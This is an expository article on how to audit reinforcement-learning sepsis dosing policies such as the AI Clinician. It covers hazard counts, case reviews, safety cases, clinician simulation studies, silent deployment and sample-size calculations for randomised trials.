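Jeter and colleagues showed that a policy built along the published lines can score well above doctors and still leave a patient with low blood pressure untreated for hours. One example is enough to show that this can happen. They did not show that the AI Clinician itself does this, or how often any policy does, and the reply was right about both.

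The remark about outliers is less reassuring, because a bedside system will be used on outliers too, and they may be the patients for whom a doctor most wants advice. The point about clinical context is stronger. If this patient was dying and the family had agreed to limit treatment, withholding drugs was correct, and no plot of doses and blood pressure could show that.

A simple count would have advanced the argument by showing how often the original policy recommended no treatment at steps where pressure was below 65. The developers had both the policy and the records in 2019, and three years later they helped to publish something close to it.

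### Choosing the cases by rule

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) used individual patients in a way that answers most of these objections. They replicated the AI Clinician on 20,090 intensive-care stays with the developers' public code, though their policy may not match the published one exactly because the clustering is random. They chose patients by stated rules and used each one only to raise a question, which they then tested on the whole cohort.

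One rule is meant to find surprisingly aggressive treatment. Ji and colleagues found 15 states in which doctors had taken the recommended action at most 1 percent of the time. They plotted the ten with the rarest recommendations and picked one for review. Patients in that state had mostly normal measurements, apart from a slightly raised white-cell count. Doctors most often gave them 30 mL of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min.

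The other rule selects cases where the simulated outcomes are surprisingly optimistic. For each real stay, the researchers simulated five courses under the learned policy from the same starting state. They then picked a starting state from which the simulated patients did far better than the real ones.

For each selected patient, the reviewers had the full clinical notes and a chart of the real blood pressure, heart rate and doses, with the five simulated courses drawn on the same axes.

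The patient with the aggressive recommendation was recovering from heart bypass surgery. Doctors had given her fluids and vasopressors after the operation and had largely stopped both by hour 20. An X-ray report had already noted signs of fluid in her lungs, and she soon received drugs to remove fluid. The policy would have restarted fluids and vasopressors at higher doses. She went home in good condition five days after the operation.

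Her simulated courses were also strange. In two of the five, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor. In another, her blood pressure didn't rise until about eight hours after a large dose, although these drugs act within minutes.

The second patient had collapsed because of a large lung tumour, with pneumonia and more than a litre of fluid around the lung. He later chose comfort care and died. In all five simulated courses, he was alive at 90 days. The reviewers thought it very unlikely that different doses of fluid and vasopressor could have produced that result.

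### From two patients to the whole cohort

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that two patients don't prove a model wrong. They turned their observations into three questions they could answer with the data.

The early discharges came from the way the developers had prepared the records. They capped each stay at 20 steps. If a patient was still in intensive care at that point, the program recorded an immediate move to "survived" or "died", depending on the outcome at 90 days. Nothing in a patient's state indicated that the limit was near, so the model could match the total number of endings only by making an ending too likely at every earlier step.

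Suppose, as an extreme case, that every patient stays exactly 20 steps and all of them look alike throughout. A model that does not track elapsed time learns that a stay has a 5 percent chance of ending at each step. Its simulated patients also stay 20 steps on average, but 23 percent of them leave within the first five (1 − 0.95⁵). This explains how Komorowski and colleagues' simulation could match the average length of stay almost exactly. Ji and colleagues note that the mismatch is clear only in the full distribution of lengths, which was bell-shaped in the records but declined steadily from the first steps in the simulation.

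The evidence for the aggressive doses came from very few patients. In the reviewed state, 161 patients had received the doctors' usual treatment and 13 of them died. Six had received the treatment the policy recommended, and all six survived. The learning program does not account for sample size, so it ranked a survival rate of 6 out of 6 above one of 148 out of 161. But if both treatments carried the same 8 percent risk of death, all six patients would survive about 60 percent of the time.

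This state was not a rare exception. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which doctors had taken the recommended action least often:

| In these 100 states | Doctors' most common action | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of observations | 35.7% | 1.5% |
| Average number of observations per state | 154.5 | 6.4 |
| States in which it includes a vasopressor | 1 | 87 |

In 49 of them, the recommended vasopressor dose was large (in the upper half of all doses given). The 100 states make up 13 percent of the 750 but contained 26 percent of the steps in the training data, so the replicated policy's advice had almost no support at about one step in four. The developers had excluded actions taken fewer than five times in a state, but that threshold was too low to prevent this.

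The third question was why simulated patients were discharged while still on vasopressors. Doctors wean patients off these drugs and monitor them before discharge. Of the recorded stays that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9 percent had a vasopressor in the last step, compared with 52.8 percent of the simulated ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that the four-hour steps contributed, because each step records only the highest dose. A patient who came off the drug early in the last step still appears to be on it, so the model learns to treat discharge on vasopressors as a good outcome.

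Any auditor with the records and the table of recommendations can repeat most of this, and the simulated courses need only the table of movements between states. However, both selection rules pick out cases of too much treatment or too much optimism, so both might have missed a patient like the one in Jeter and colleagues' paper. An auditor should also list the states in which doctors nearly always treat and the policy does not.

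### Records that move the estimate

Another way to choose cases is to ask which records the value estimate depends on. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, define the influence of a record as the change in the estimate when they leave that record out:

influence of record j = (estimate without j) − (estimate with every record)

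The method flags any record whose removal changes the estimate by more than 5 percent. For fitted Q-evaluation, a record is one step of one patient's stay, and formulas give the exact influence of every step without refitting the model thousands of times.

If no record exceeds the threshold, the estimate at least doesn't depend on a few data points. If some do, a clinician judges whether each one shows a typical response to treatment. No clinician is needed when an influential step leads to a condition in which no similar patient received the treatment that the policy would choose next, because the data then can't support an evaluation of that policy.

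The researchers tested the method on patients with acute low blood pressure in MIMIC-III. The evaluation set had 346 stays and 6,863 steps, and the method flagged six steps. Removing one of them would have changed the estimate by 29 percent. At that step, the patient's blood pressure fell sharply and recovered without treatment. An intensive-care specialist who reviewed the surrounding hours found that the patient was alert and passing normal amounts of urine, and concluded that the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief, unimportant dip. At another flagged step, a patient deteriorated suddenly but treatment appeared only in the following step, which the specialist attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected the two records, the method no longer flagged them.

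A single doubtful blood-pressure reading among nearly seven thousand steps had therefore accounted for more than a quarter of the result, and a confidence interval would not have shown which reading it was.

With importance weights the unit is a whole patient, and the calculation needs no special software. If patient j holds a share s of the total weight and has outcome score R, then leaving that patient out of a weighted estimate V changes it by

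s/(1 − s) × (V − R)

Suppose thirty patients each have a weight of 1 and 24 of them survive, while a thirty-first patient has a weight of 50 and also survives. If survival scores +100 and death scores -100, the weighted estimate is 85. The thirty-first patient accounts for 62.5 percent of the total weight, and without that patient the estimate is 60.

Which patients are most influential depends on the estimator as well as the data. In Gottesman and colleagues' cancer simulation, the set of most influential patients was different for each of three estimators, so an auditor should repeat the check for each reported estimate. Reviewers also need a rule for making corrections, because they can justify whatever answer they prefer if they examine only the records that favour the policy or know which way each correction will move the result. It is safer to hide the direction of a record's influence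 until they have judged the record.

### Counting four hazards

Case reviews suggest what can go wrong. To learn how often it does, an auditor has to define each dangerous decision precisely enough for a computer to count it. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) did this for the AI Clinician. The team included three of the AI Clinician's original developers, along with safety engineers from the University of York.

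They defined four hazards, one for too little and one for too much of each drug, and searched 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III for them. Pressures in the table are in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough sign of how full the circulation is.

| Hazardous decision | Patient's condition | Data points in that condition | Doctors took the hazardous decision |
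|---|---|---|---|
| A. No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B. Maximum vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C. No fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D. Maximum fluid dose (over 240 mL an hour) | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

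In all four situations, the AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors made, although the difference for hazard C was not statistically significant. Because there is no agreed exact cut-off for low or high blood pressure, Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds.

In total, doctors took one of the four decisions at 21,489 data points and the AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079, about 6 percent fewer. (The doctors' counts in the table add up to exactly 1,000 more than that total. Some decisions may fall under two hazards, or there may be a slip in the arithmetic.)

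These totals also give a minimum for hazard A, the one that matches Jeter and colleagues' patient. The AI Clinician did no worse than the doctors on B, C and D, so those three can account for at most 6,859 of its 20,079 hazardous recommendations. At least 13,220 must therefore be hazard A, which means the AI Clinician recommended little or no treatment at 45 percent or more of the data points where blood pressure was below 55.

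The advice at issue in the 2019 dispute, to leave very low blood pressure untreated, was common in the developers' own policy and not peculiar to one patient or one rebuilt model. The doctors had left it untreated slightly more often. Some of these readings must have been brief dips or measurement errors, like the one the intensive-care specialist found, but we can't tell from the count alone which patients were in danger.

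### Were the doctors' decisions really dangerous?

Festor and colleagues looked at which patients doctors had treated in these ways. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, possibly because those patients otherwise seemed well. Patients who stayed on the maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure tended to be sicker. They may have needed a high dose earlier that nobody then reduced.

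Some of the decisions were probably deliberate and correct. A patient with bleeding around the brain and narrowed arteries may need unusually high blood pressure. Some dying patients also remained in the data, despite attempts to exclude them, and for them leaving low blood pressure untreated would be part of comfort care. Part of a policy's advantage over the doctors on these counts therefore comes from disagreeing with choices they made for good reasons.

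The counts are of data points, so a patient with low pressure for ten hours may be counted many times. An auditor should ask for the number of patients as well. The counts also cover only situations that arose under the doctors' treatment. If staff followed the policy from the start, patients would reach different conditions, and some hazards might occur more or less often than in the records.

### Retraining with penalties

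*Rewards and reprimands* (University of York, 2022), written by the project's researchers, reports that the safety analysis had found that no fixed rule stopped the AI Clinician from making obviously dangerous recommendations. Festor and colleagues then changed the reward, subtracting 30 points for each hazardous decision in the training records, and trained a new policy. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error.

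The new policy made 18,929 hazardous recommendations, 12 percent fewer than the doctors' total and 6 percent fewer than the original policy's. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 41 percent of the data points with pressure below 55 would still get little or no treatment.

The size of the penalty helps explain why so many hazardous decisions remained. On the AI Clinician's ±100 scale, a 30-point penalty equals 15 percentage points of survival, so the learning program will keep a hazardous decision wherever the records seem to show a larger survival benefit. Confounding by severity can easily create the appearance of such a benefit, because the patients whose low blood pressure doctors treated most aggressively were often closest to death. Clustering may add to the problem. If a state includes patients with pressures of 50 and 60, they all get the same advice, whatever the penalty.

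A fixed rule applied after the policy chooses avoids both difficulties, because it can use the patient's actual blood pressure. Gross describes a version called shielding, in which a separate program replaces any action outside an approved set. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) combines limits on vital signs with a guard against treatments in conditions that the records don't cover. But a fixed rule would need an exception for the patient with bleeding around the brain. For a policy that only gives advice, a warning to the doctor may be enough.

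Festor and colleagues report that retraining lowered the estimated policy value from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors, and conclude that the safer policy performs about as well. These values are not believable, though the hazard counts don't depend on them. A value of 0 on a ±100 scale means that as many patients died as survived, whatever the discount factor, but fewer than a quarter of the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III patients died. A value of 99.5 means that almost nobody would die. The two policies' values are also on different scales, as Festor and colleagues point out, because only the new policy's value includes penalties. A fair comparison would score both policies on survival alone.

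### From a list of hazards to a safety case

Hazard counts are most useful as evidence in a safety case, the kind of argument that England's NHS standards require. Festor and colleagues followed a method called AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out for any machine-learned component, from cancer screening to self-driving cars. It has six stages:

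| Stage | Question for a sepsis policy |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Which kinds of harm to patients could the policy contribute to? |
| Safety requirements | What measurable limit would control each one? |
| Data management | Do the records represent the patients and situations that matter for those limits? |
| Model learning | How did the developers build the limits into training? |
| Verification | Does the finished policy stay within the limits on separate data? |
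| Deployment | Does it still do so inside the hospital's own systems? |

At each stage, the developers write down a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it. A failure at one stage can send them back to an earlier one. Festor and colleagues did not cover data management or testing in the field, so their work provides only part of the evidence needed for a safety case.

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest worked example. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers examined vasopressor delivery using a fixed list of prompts: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. From these they derived six hazards, including giving the drug late, giving the wrong dose, and changing the dose suddenly between two consecutive doses.

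They followed up the sudden change. Norepinephrine leaves the body within minutes, so an abrupt drop can cause a collapse in blood pressure and an abrupt rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. They traced 19 possible causes, from a kinked tube or a nurse's miscalculation to a badly designed reward. Then they counted. In a test set of 2,160 patients, they looked for any change of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min from one step to the next:

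| Policy | Patients with a sudden change |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (3%) |
| Learned policy (an earlier neural-network design, not the AI Clinician) | 756 (35%) |
| The same design, with the last dose change as an input and a penalty for jumps | 170 (8%) |

The 35 percent figure shows why an audit has to look at consecutive recommendations. Each dose may be reasonable by itself, so a histogram of doses would not reveal the problem.

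Jia and colleagues concluded that the modified policy met their requirement that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice", but whether 8 percent is close to 3 percent is debatable. Hawkins and colleagues advise stating explicitly how much risk is acceptable, and a numerical limit set before the test would have settled whether the policy met the requirement. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require stronger evidence, which would justify a strict limit for a drug that acts within minutes.

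Jia and colleagues draw the safety case as a tree. The top claim is that the treatment's risks are under control. It divides into separate claims for fluids and vasopressors, then for each hazard, then for each barrier against that hazard, with test results at the ends of the branches. They completed the branch for sudden dose changes and marked the others as undeveloped. An auditor of such a safety case should look for undeveloped branches first, because they mark dangers nobody has yet addressed.

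### Hazards that unfold over several steps

AMLAS was mainly for classifiers, where each output is right or wrong by itself. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it to reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They argue that safety requirements for a learned policy should usually describe a whole sequence of steps, because a single action is hard to label as safe or unsafe. In their example, a simulated delivery vehicle must not spend longer than 20 time steps in a danger zone. They also ask for an independent team to write the verification plan.

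Each of Festor and colleagues' hazards is defined at a single moment. An auditor might extend them to sequences by counting patients whose blood pressure stays below 55 for three hours in a row while the policy keeps recommending no treatment. This would ignore a single bad reading and identify patients like the one in Jeter and colleagues' plot.

Gross's software can calculate the exact probability of such sequences, for example the chance that a patient passes through a given condition before dying. But the result is exact only for the simulator. ICU-Sepsis fills in the effects of most state–action pairs with an average, so a probability that depends on those pairs is only as reliable as that average.

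Other recent work concerns the limits of safety cases. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) points out that England's two clinical-safety standards were designed for software with predictable logic, so a hazard log can meet them without explaining why a learned policy made a particular recommendation. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* finds that methods like AMLAS don't fully cover how doctors interact with the software, including whether they catch unsafe advice. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes a safety case that follows the individual patient, since a system that was suitable on the first day may stop being suitable when the patient's condition changes.

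### Checking a subgroup

A low overall count of dangerous recommendations can hide a high rate in a small group. Carey and colleagues looked for this problem in pregnancy, which affects blood pressure and white-cell counts even in healthy women. They rebuilt Jia and colleagues' modified policy and compared its advice for 74 patients with pregnancy-related diagnoses with its advice for 370 others of the same sex and similar age. The two groups had similar organ-failure scores, and about 30 percent of each had died by 90 days.

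The policy recommended similar vasopressor doses for pregnant and non-pregnant patients, whereas the doctors had given slightly more to those who were not pregnant. Carey and colleagues took this as a sign that the policy is fair, reasoning that pregnant patients should get the same treatment unless evidence suggests otherwise. They add that doctors still debate this, and that 74 patients are too few for a strong conclusion.

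Similar advice for pregnant and non-pregnant patients is reassuring only if the same dose suits both groups. If it doesn't, a policy that ignores pregnancy will give both groups similar advice and harm one of them. A better check would count hazardous recommendations in each group separately, with thresholds adjusted for pregnancy where doctors think that necessary.

Such a count can miss rare dangers when the group is small. If a hazard never appears among n patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence, which is about 4 percent for 74 patients. A policy that endangers one pregnant patient in 50 would endanger none in a group of 74 about 22 percent of the time. To look for rarer dangers, an auditor can run the policy on invented cases, for example by taking real patients' records and changing only the measurements that pregnancy alters. This shows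 what the policy would recommend, but not how the patients would fare.

### Dangers that nobody listed

All these counts can miss dangerous recommendations because they include only the hazards somebody thought of. Ji and colleagues' bypass patient is an example. The policy recommended giving her 848 mL of fluid over four hours, or 212 mL an hour, which is below Festor and colleagues' limit of 240. The recommended vasopressor dose of 0.13 was far below their limit of 0.65, and starting it would not have counted as a sudden change under Jia and colleagues' definition. A patient with fluid in her lungs would have received more fluid and an unnecessary drug, and the advice would have counted as safe under every one of these tests. Festor and colleagues list giving fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs among the hazards still to add.

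To catch more errors, specialists can rate every plausible action in advance. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did this in *First, do NOHARM* for language models that answer doctors' written requests for specialist advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 real cases for how much good or harm each would do. Omitting a necessary action counted as an error, as did recommending a harmful one. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the model, and omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors.

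These cases involve consultations, not intensive-care dosing, so the rates don't carry over, but an auditor can reuse two features of the design. Wu and colleagues scored a "do nothing" response on the same cases and found potential for severe harm in 37 percent of them, so readers can see how much better the advice is than inaction. They also rewrote each case in ways that shouldn't change the right answer, and every model did worse on the rewritten versions. An auditor could test a sepsis policy the same way by changing a blood-pressure reading by 1 or 2 mmHg and checking whether the recommended dose jumps.

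Expert rating is slow, and 29 physicians produced the 12,747 ratings in that study. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) proposes using panels of language models instead. They could help sort thousands of recommendations for human review, but they may share blind spots with the system under test, particularly if that system is also a language model.

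For a dosing policy, the simplest safeguard is to have clinicians read some recommendations chosen at random, in addition to those chosen by rule. When they find a new kind of danger, it can be defined so that a computer can count its occurrences across the cohort. A random sample also gives an upper limit on how common dangerous recommendations are. If clinicians read one recommendation from each of 300 randomly chosen patients and find nothing dangerous, then at most about 1 percent of patients would get a recommendation at the sampled moment that those clinicians would recognise as dangerous from the records. To lower that limit to one in a thousand, they would have to read recommendations for 3,000 patients and still find nothing dangerous.

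## How to test a policy with clinicians and patients before it guides care

Reading a policy's recommendations doesn't show what treatment patients will get, because a doctor may accept the recommended dose, change it, delay it or ignore it. The patient's outcome depends on both the policy and the doctor's response, a combination that *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* calls a joint human–AI policy. The policy value, however, assumes that staff follow every recommendation exactly.

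Suppose a policy makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them dangerous. Doctors stop 83 percent of the dangerous ones and 29 percent of the others, the rates from a simulation study described below. Eight or nine dangerous recommendations then get through, but doctors also block about 275 sound ones. The hazard count would therefore overstate the harm, and the policy value would overstate any benefit. An auditor can measure the size of these errors only by testing the policy and the doctors together.

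### The order of the tests

The Evidence Ladder, a review from September 2026, sorts the evidence for a policy into six steps: formulating the problem, checking what can be learned from the data, estimating the policy value, stress testing, prospective evaluation, and monitoring after launch. An auditor can do the first four with past records. For prospective evaluation, the review recommends moving from simulation through external validation, silent running and limited use to a controlled trial, as far as the risk allows. The table adapts this order and includes clinicians in the simulations.

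| Stage | What happens | What a good result permits one to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Auditors apply the policy to past records and stress-test the result | The policy is worth testing further |
| Simulation with clinicians | Doctors treat mock or past patients with the advice in view | Doctors usually catch the kinds of bad advice in the test |
| Silent running | The software advises on current patients, but the treating staff don't see the advice | The software works on live data, and listed hazards are no more common than in the old records |
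| Limited use | A few doctors see the advice and may act on it, under close supervision | Staff can work with the system, and frequent serious harm is unlikely |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets care with the advice | Offering the advice improves the measured outcome, or at least doesn't worsen it by more than a set margin, in similar hospitals |
| Monitoring after launch | The hospital tracks advice, overrides and outcomes | Nothing measured suggests that the trial result has stopped applying |

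A narrative review proposes the ladder but doesn't test whether following it prevents harm. The review's most practical suggestion is that every report should name the highest stage a policy has reached, so that readers know immediately whether a policy with a high value has ever advised on a live patient.

### Whether doctors stop unsafe advice

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a London simulation suite. The team included three of the AI Clinician's developers. Each doctor saw six mock patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart, a screen for the AI's advice and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctor chose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour, saw the advice, and chose again. The doctor then said whether they would stop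 the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers wrote the advice rather than taking it from the AI Clinician or any other real system. Each doctor got four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme underdoses or overdoses of one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation was a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. Specialists who did not take part in the study checked that the scenarios were credible.

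Doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations (95 percent confidence interval 75 to 91) and 29 percent of the safe ones (21 to 37). About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations went unstopped. The article's abstract gives 92 percent for unsafe recommendations because it also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the advice. But doctors had asked for a second opinion 40 percent of the time before they saw any advice, so the advice probably had little influence on some of these requests. An auditor should use the 83 percent figure for a unit where a senior doctor is not always available.

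Even a doctor who would stop an unsafe dose may be influenced by it. On average, vasopressor doses shifted by 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. (Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice, by 40 mL an hour compared with 80.) The researchers measured influence as

(final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. But the same fraction of a larger gap is a larger change. A doctor who planned to give 0.10, saw a recommendation of 0.90 and moved a tenth of the way would give 0.18.

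In one of the two unsafe scenarios, the nurse also made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it.

### What explanations changed

The screen showed four explanations together: how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, the predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most important measurements, and the three most influential training examples. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI screen drew more glances when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962, compared with 704 when it was safe). The explanations drew 94 glances each with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small to confirm with only 19 doctors. Doctors also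 did not check the chart or the monitor significantly more when the advice was unsafe.

The doctors rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations. Since every doctor saw all four explanations every time, the experiment can't show whether explanations changed the number of unsafe recommendations that doctors stopped. The results still give a reason to test a system's explanations before accepting them as a safeguard.

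Several features of the study probably made unsafe advice easier to catch than it would be on a ward. The doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the stopping rate. In Ji and colleagues' case review, by contrast, the advice to give more fluid to a bypass patient with fluid in her lungs involved ordinary-looking doses. The doctors had no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. A third of the advice was unsafe, but the share should be far smaller in a real unit, where a doctor who has seen a hundred sensible recommendations may check the next one less carefully. However, doctors on a ward can watch a real patient over several hours, which might help them notice a mistake.

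### What doctors do with unfamiliar advice

An earlier study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), used recommendations from a working model. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician with records from 18,143 patients in MIMIC-IV and tested it with 24 intensive-care clinicians in the United States. Each clinician made decisions about four past patients over a video call. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what doctors had most often done for such patients.

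The clinicians treated the first patient without advice. For the second, they saw only a recommendation. For the third, they also saw a chart of the measurements that defined the patient's state. For the fourth, the screen showed five ranked alternatives and how often doctors had chosen each. The clinicians decided only whether to raise, lower or maintain the dose of each drug.

With advice, the clinicians' choices matched the model's on both drugs about 42 percent of the time. Without advice, they matched 33 percent of the time, so the model can take credit for little of the agreement. Explanations made clinicians rate the advice as more useful and feel more confident, but did not make them follow it more often. (Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so practice may account for some of the change in ratings.)

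Seven clinicians ignored the advice in every decision. Three accepted or rejected it as a whole, depending on how sure they were, and two always accepted at least part of it. Twelve, the largest group, negotiated. In 14 of their 36 decisions, they agreed with the advice on one drug but not the other, and some agreed with the treatment but postponed it.

Clinicians may adopt only part of a model's advice, and a policy value estimated beforehand doesn't cover the mixed treatments that result. With advice on the screen, agreement with the senior doctors' usual choice fell from 63 to 50 percent, but clinicians fully followed the model in only 6 of the 36 decisions that departed from that choice. Although these changes were not statistically significant, they suggest that advice can lead to a treatment that neither the model nor most senior doctors would choose.

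In the interviews, clinicians also made complaints that the developers could act on. One compared a recommended 75 mL of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven said they would first gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluid was likely to help. The model had no access to such tests, so a doctor who overrides it may be right even if its advice suits most patients with the same recorded measurements.

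The two studies measure different risks. A team that rejects all unfamiliar advice is well protected against bad advice but gains nothing from a better policy. An auditor should therefore ask how often doctors stop unsafe advice and how often they follow sound advice that differs from their own plan.

### What silent running can show

During silent running, doctors who are not treating the patient can review the advice that the treating staff don't see. Data faults often appear first. A laboratory result that looks complete in a research database may reach the live system two hours late, and a pump may not transmit its infusion rate. The log should therefore keep each measurement as the software received it, with its time of arrival. If the log also records the recommendation and the dose given, an auditor can count hazardous advice on current patients and measure how often the policy disagrees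 with staff. Reviewers should write down their own dose before they see the policy's, because the advice may influence them too.

Silent running can't show whether the policy improves outcomes, because the policy doesn't affect anyone's care. Comparing death rates between patients whose doctors happened to agree with the policy and patients whose doctors didn't would bring back confounding by severity. Silent running also doesn't test the policy's full course of treatment. If the policy would have started a vasopressor at hour 4 and the doctors did not, its advice at hour 8 is for a patient who never had the drug.

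Silent deployment also raises ethical problems. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, points out that it complicates informed consent and *equipoise* (the trial is justified only if there is genuine uncertainty about which option is better). A reviewer may notice a danger that the treating staff have missed, so the protocol should state beforehand when the reviewer must call the ward. After such a call, the log should record that the patient's care was no longer independent of the system.

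### The AI Clinician's two prospective studies

Imperial College London sponsored two studies that were to test the AI Clinician, first with its results hidden from the doctors on duty and then at the bedside. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the official UK summary of the first study, records a favourable ethics opinion on 25 January 2022 and a planned duration of about 19 months. XP1 was to run in two NHS trusts.

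According to MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, a copy of the registry entry, XP1 records missing data, delays, technical faults, the doses patients received, hourly organ-failure scores and deaths. Doctors evaluating the system state the dose they would choose before and after seeing the AI's, and rate the AI's dose from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The recruitment target is 15, but the entry doesn't specify how many are patients and how many are doctors. Even if all 15 were patients and the AI's advice was hazardous for none of them, it could still be hazardous for as many as 18 percent of patients.

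MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the second study, with a target of 64. The system would run in real time on bedside computers in four intensive-care units, three at Imperial's hospitals and one at University College London Hospitals. Senior doctors would see the advice and record whether the dose seemed right, whether they would change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it. The main outcomes concern feasibility, such as how quickly the system responds and how often it fails. XP2 has no control group, and its stated purpose is to prepare for a large randomised trial.

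It is unclear whether XP2 ever enrolled anyone. Syfrah (2023), a trial-tracking site, lists planned dates of 28 February to 30 June 2023 and no update since that February. *AI Clinician XP2*, a registry summary from June 2026, still gives the status as "unknown", which the registry uses when a study has passed its planned end and nobody has confirmed its status for two years. XP1 was still listed as "recruiting" in a 2025 copy of its entry, although the XP2 entry had described XP1's safety test in the past tense two years earlier. None of these entries reports results.

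As of late 2026, the public evidence on the AI Clinician is still largely retrospective. *Precision medicine in sepsis*, a review from November 2026, still cites the 2018 link between doses and survival, but says it does not show that following the model benefits patients and calls for randomised comparisons. HDR UK also lists a project in which the team planned to retrain the model on UK data. A retrained model is a new policy, so an auditor should ask which version any future results describe.

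### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose 21 percent of patients die with usual care and 18 percent would die if doctors had the advice. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The 1.96 allows a 5 percent risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Filling in the numbers gives

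n = 7.84 × (0.1659 + 0.1476) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,730

The trial needs about 5,460 patients in total. Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumption | Death rates | Total patients |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point fall | 21% and 18% | 5,460 |
| The same, with a 90 percent chance of detecting it | 21% and 18% | 7,300 |
| Ten percent relative fall | 21% and 18.9% | 11,350 |
| Doctors follow only half the advice, which halves the benefit | 21% and 19.5% | 22,500 |
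| Three-point fall, with whole units randomised, 100 patients in each | 21% and 18% | 10,870 |

The ten percent fall is the developers' own estimate, given in the XP1 registry entry. The AI Clinician's 2018 policy value implies a much larger fall, to almost no deaths.

The fourth row shows why simulation studies should come before a trial. If doctors follow half of the advice, the trial must be about four times as large, so developers need a realistic estimate of uptake when they plan it.

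### Choices in the design

A trial that randomises individual patients can be the smallest, but the same doctors then treat both groups. A doctor who learns from the system to start vasopressors early may do so for the control patients too, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Randomising doctors avoids this only where one doctor manages a patient's whole course of treatment, but intensive-care staff work in shifts. Clinical Trials Arena reports a 2026 trial that randomised 66 doctors, who treated 301 patients with sepsis, to test feedback from a language model. The trial aimed to improve compliance with a care protocol, and detecting that improvement takes far fewer patients than detecting a difference in deaths.

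Randomising whole units keeps the groups separate but requires more patients, because people in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. The required number of patients is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per unit and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 100 patients per unit and a ρ of 0.01, this factor is 1.99, and the trial needs about 109 units.

The main outcome for a sepsis policy should be survival to a fixed day, such as day 90, as in a retrospective audit. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* also calls for safety-focused outcomes, which can be based on the hazard definitions applied to past records. Control patients should get the same extra review of their condition, without the dose recommendation. Otherwise, any benefit could be due to the added attention.

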